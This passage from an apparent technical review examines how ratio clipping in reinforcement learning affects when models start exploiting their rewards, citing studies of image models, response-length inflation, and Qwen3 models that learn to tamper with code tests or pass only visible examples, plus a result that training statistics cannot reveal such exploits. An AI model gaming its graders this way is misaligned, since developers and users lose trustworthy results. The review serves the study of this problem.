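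$$\ln r = -\frac{\lVert\Delta\mu\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2\Delta t} - \frac{\Delta\mu\cdot u}{\sigma\sqrt{\Delta t}}$$

where Δμ is how far training has shifted the average movement, σ is the noise level, Δ*t* is the length of the step and *u* is the random noise drawn during sampling. The second term averages to zero. The first is never positive, so ratios tend to fall below 1. In the standard method, the share of samples above the upper bound stayed at zero throughout training, while many fell below the lower bound in the final step. The clip therefore removed some penalties and no rewards.

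The first term is minus the KL divergence between the old and new policies, so the average log ratio is negative for language models too, although Wang and colleagues present this downward shift as a difference from them. The more important difference is probably the size of the shift relative to the clip range. The standard image runs used a clip range of only 0.0001.

Their correction removes the shift and gives the ratios a similar spread at every step, which made upper and lower clipping about equally common. It also evens out gradient sizes. To detect exploitation, they compared the training reward with a quality score. This score is the average of three separate image scorers, set so that the model scores 1 before training.

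| Model | What the reward measured | Reward, standard | Reward, corrected | Quality, standard | Quality, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M | Following instructions | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SD3.5-M | Predicted human preference | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| SD3.5-M | Accurate text in images | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Flux.1-dev | Following instructions | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
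| Flux.1-dev | Accurate text in images | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

The corrected method had better quality in all five comparisons at almost the same reward and after the same number of steps, so slower learning doesn't explain the difference. Human raters who compared 100 pairs of images also preferred its results. The method didn't eliminate exploitation, since quality in the first row still fell 11% below its starting level. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that better clipping can't repair a flawed reward.

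Several other settings changed along with the clip. The corrected runs used a third of the standard learning rate on SD3.5-M and two-thirds on Flux.1-dev. The clip range shrank from 0.0001 to 0.000002 in most runs, partly because the correction changes the scale of the ratios. A separate comparison, which added the parts of the correction one at a time, is more informative. Removing the downward shift alone considerably reduced the loss of quality, and this is the part that should let the upper bound act on rewarded samples. But Wang and colleagues show this result only as curves and don't state the learning rate for each version.

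These runs are good evidence that upper clipping can limit reward exploitation. They are much weaker evidence about clip-higher, because raising the bound from 1.2 to 1.28 is a far smaller change than making the bound inactive.

#### A tighter limit and longer answers

If looser limits speed up exploitation, tighter ones should slow it down. Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, tested a method that, despite its name, restrains rewarded tokens more than the ordinary clip does. CFPO replaces the clipped term with

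$$rA - \frac{|A|}{2\varepsilon}(r-1)^2$$

The second part is a penalty that grows as the ratio moves away from 1. The table shows how strongly each objective pushes a token's ratio up when the token's advantage is +1 and ε is 0.2.

| Ratio | Push, ordinary clip | Push, CFPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.15 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1.3 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |

CFPO's gradient weakens as soon as a token's probability ratio rises above 1, reaches zero at 1.2, and then reverses, which pulls the ratio back toward 1.2. A larger advantage strengthens the gradient on both sides of 1.2 but doesn't change where it reaches zero.

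Çağatan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on general requests with a learned reward model, using either CFPO or the ordinary clip. Both versions computed advantages with RLOO and made at least eight updates per batch, so the clip could take effect. Responses grew longer as the reward rose with the ordinary clip, but their length stayed stable with CFPO. The paper plots these lengths without giving numbers, but AlpacaEval 2.0 allows a numerical check because it reports both raw and length-corrected win rates.

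| Training | Raw win rate (%) | Length-corrected (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 5.2 | −1.7 |
| Ordinary clip | 18.2 | 7.3 | 10.9 |
| Ordinary clip, no KL penalty | 16.4 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| CFPO | 17.1 | 11.3 | 5.8 |
| CFPO, no KL penalty | 16.1 | 11.6 | 4.5 |

The raw win rates are similar, but correcting for length lowers the score of the model trained with the ordinary clip much more, so length seems to account for a larger part of that model's gain. Length probably helped the CFPO model too, because its raw score is nearly six points higher than its corrected score, although Çağatan and colleagues describe the two as consistent. The KL penalty, which was very weak in these runs, made little difference.

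CFPO also reduced performance on other tasks less than the ordinary clip did. On a test of following precise instructions, the score fell from 59.6% before training to 47.0% with the ordinary clip and 55.6% with CFPO. Average performance on six general benchmarks fell by 12% with the ordinary clip and 4% with CFPO.

The results are consistent with stronger restraint slowing exploitation, but they don't show which part of the restraint matters. CFPO weakens updates inside the bounds as well as outside them, and it treats penalties the same way as rewards. It also raised the reward more slowly at first, so some of the difference in length may come from less optimisation rather than from optimisation that exploits the reward less. None of the scores come with a measure of variation between runs.

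Length is also a weak test of the argument about rare tokens, because clip-higher should most help features that depend on an unlikely opening, and a longer answer doesn't need one. The comparison of DPPO and GRPO under a learned reward doesn't settle the question either, because Qi and colleagues did not report when exploitation began with each method.

#### What else changes the onset?

The largest set of measurements of when exploitation begins comes from Deng and colleagues, who ran GRPO 325 times under 33 combinations of settings. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on LeetCode programming problems in two environments. In one, a response could earn full reward by interfering with how its code was tested, and in the other, by satisfying only the examples in the prompt. A detector labelled every response as correct, exploiting or neither.

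The results support one part of the case for an effect, because rare behaviour did take over. In the second environment, many responses that passed only the visible examples were honest but faulty attempts. Clear exploits were much rarer, but they came to dominate.

But the starting rate did not determine the onset. Some models that exploited the grader more often before training took considerably longer to reach the halfway mark. With the same starting model, the onset also depended on these settings:

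- **Responses per prompt.** More responses brought exploitation forward. If an exploit has a probability of 0.01, a group of 16 includes it 15% of the time and a group of 64 includes it 47% of the time. Larger groups also made each batch larger, so discovery may not be the whole explanation.
- **Learning rate.** The default was 7 × 10⁻⁵. At 3 × 10⁻⁵, a typical run seems not to have reached onset at all. The paper doesn't state this directly, but it assigns the last training step to runs that never reach the threshold, and two different methods predicted the median for this setting with zero error.
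- **Order of the problems.** Four orders that the researchers designed and chose with the help of a simulator delayed onset by 96.6% on average, compared with four simpler orders. One of the simpler orders put the most exploitable problems first, which may flatter the comparison.

The order of the problems therefore had a much larger effect than the 26% that clip-higher could produce in the idealised case. A learning rate low enough to prevent exploitation from starting would have an even larger effect.

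The simulator predicts how often the model will exploit each problem as training goes on. It follows the probability of each kind of response to every problem and updates it after each batch:

$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t)\odot S_t + \beta(B_t)$$

*S* holds the probabilities and *B* is the sampled batch. The factor α strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and β sets how much of what the model learns on one problem carries over to others. After fitting the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, Deng and colleagues predicted the median onset for eight settings of the larger one with an average error of 11.3%. But they did not vary the clip range or list its value, so the simulator was not fitted to any data on the effect of a different bound.

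The clip may have had no effect in these runs. The dataset contains about 75,400 optimisation steps and 19.3 million responses, or 256 responses per step. If each step was a single update on fresh responses, no bound could have removed a gradient. The runs would then show how quickly exploitation develops without ratio clipping.

Onset also varies enough between repeated runs to hide a real effect. Deng and colleagues ran each of the eight settings ten times and used five runs to predict the median onset of the other five. The average error was 23.5%, and for one setting it was 44.5%. Even if clip-higher brought onset forward by the full 26%, a comparison of two groups of five runs could easily miss it, or could show a similar difference when clip-higher had no effect.

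Ordinary training statistics also would not show whether a looser upper bound speeds up exploitation. Moya and colleagues prove that, without outside information about which answers are correct, no monitor can distinguish a run with exploits from one in which every accepted answer is right. This holds even if the monitor has all rewards, probabilities and gradients, from which it could also compute entropy and clip fractions. If the reward rises faster after a developer loosens the upper bound, the model may be finding better solutions or exploiting the grader sooner, and someone has to check the answers to find out which.
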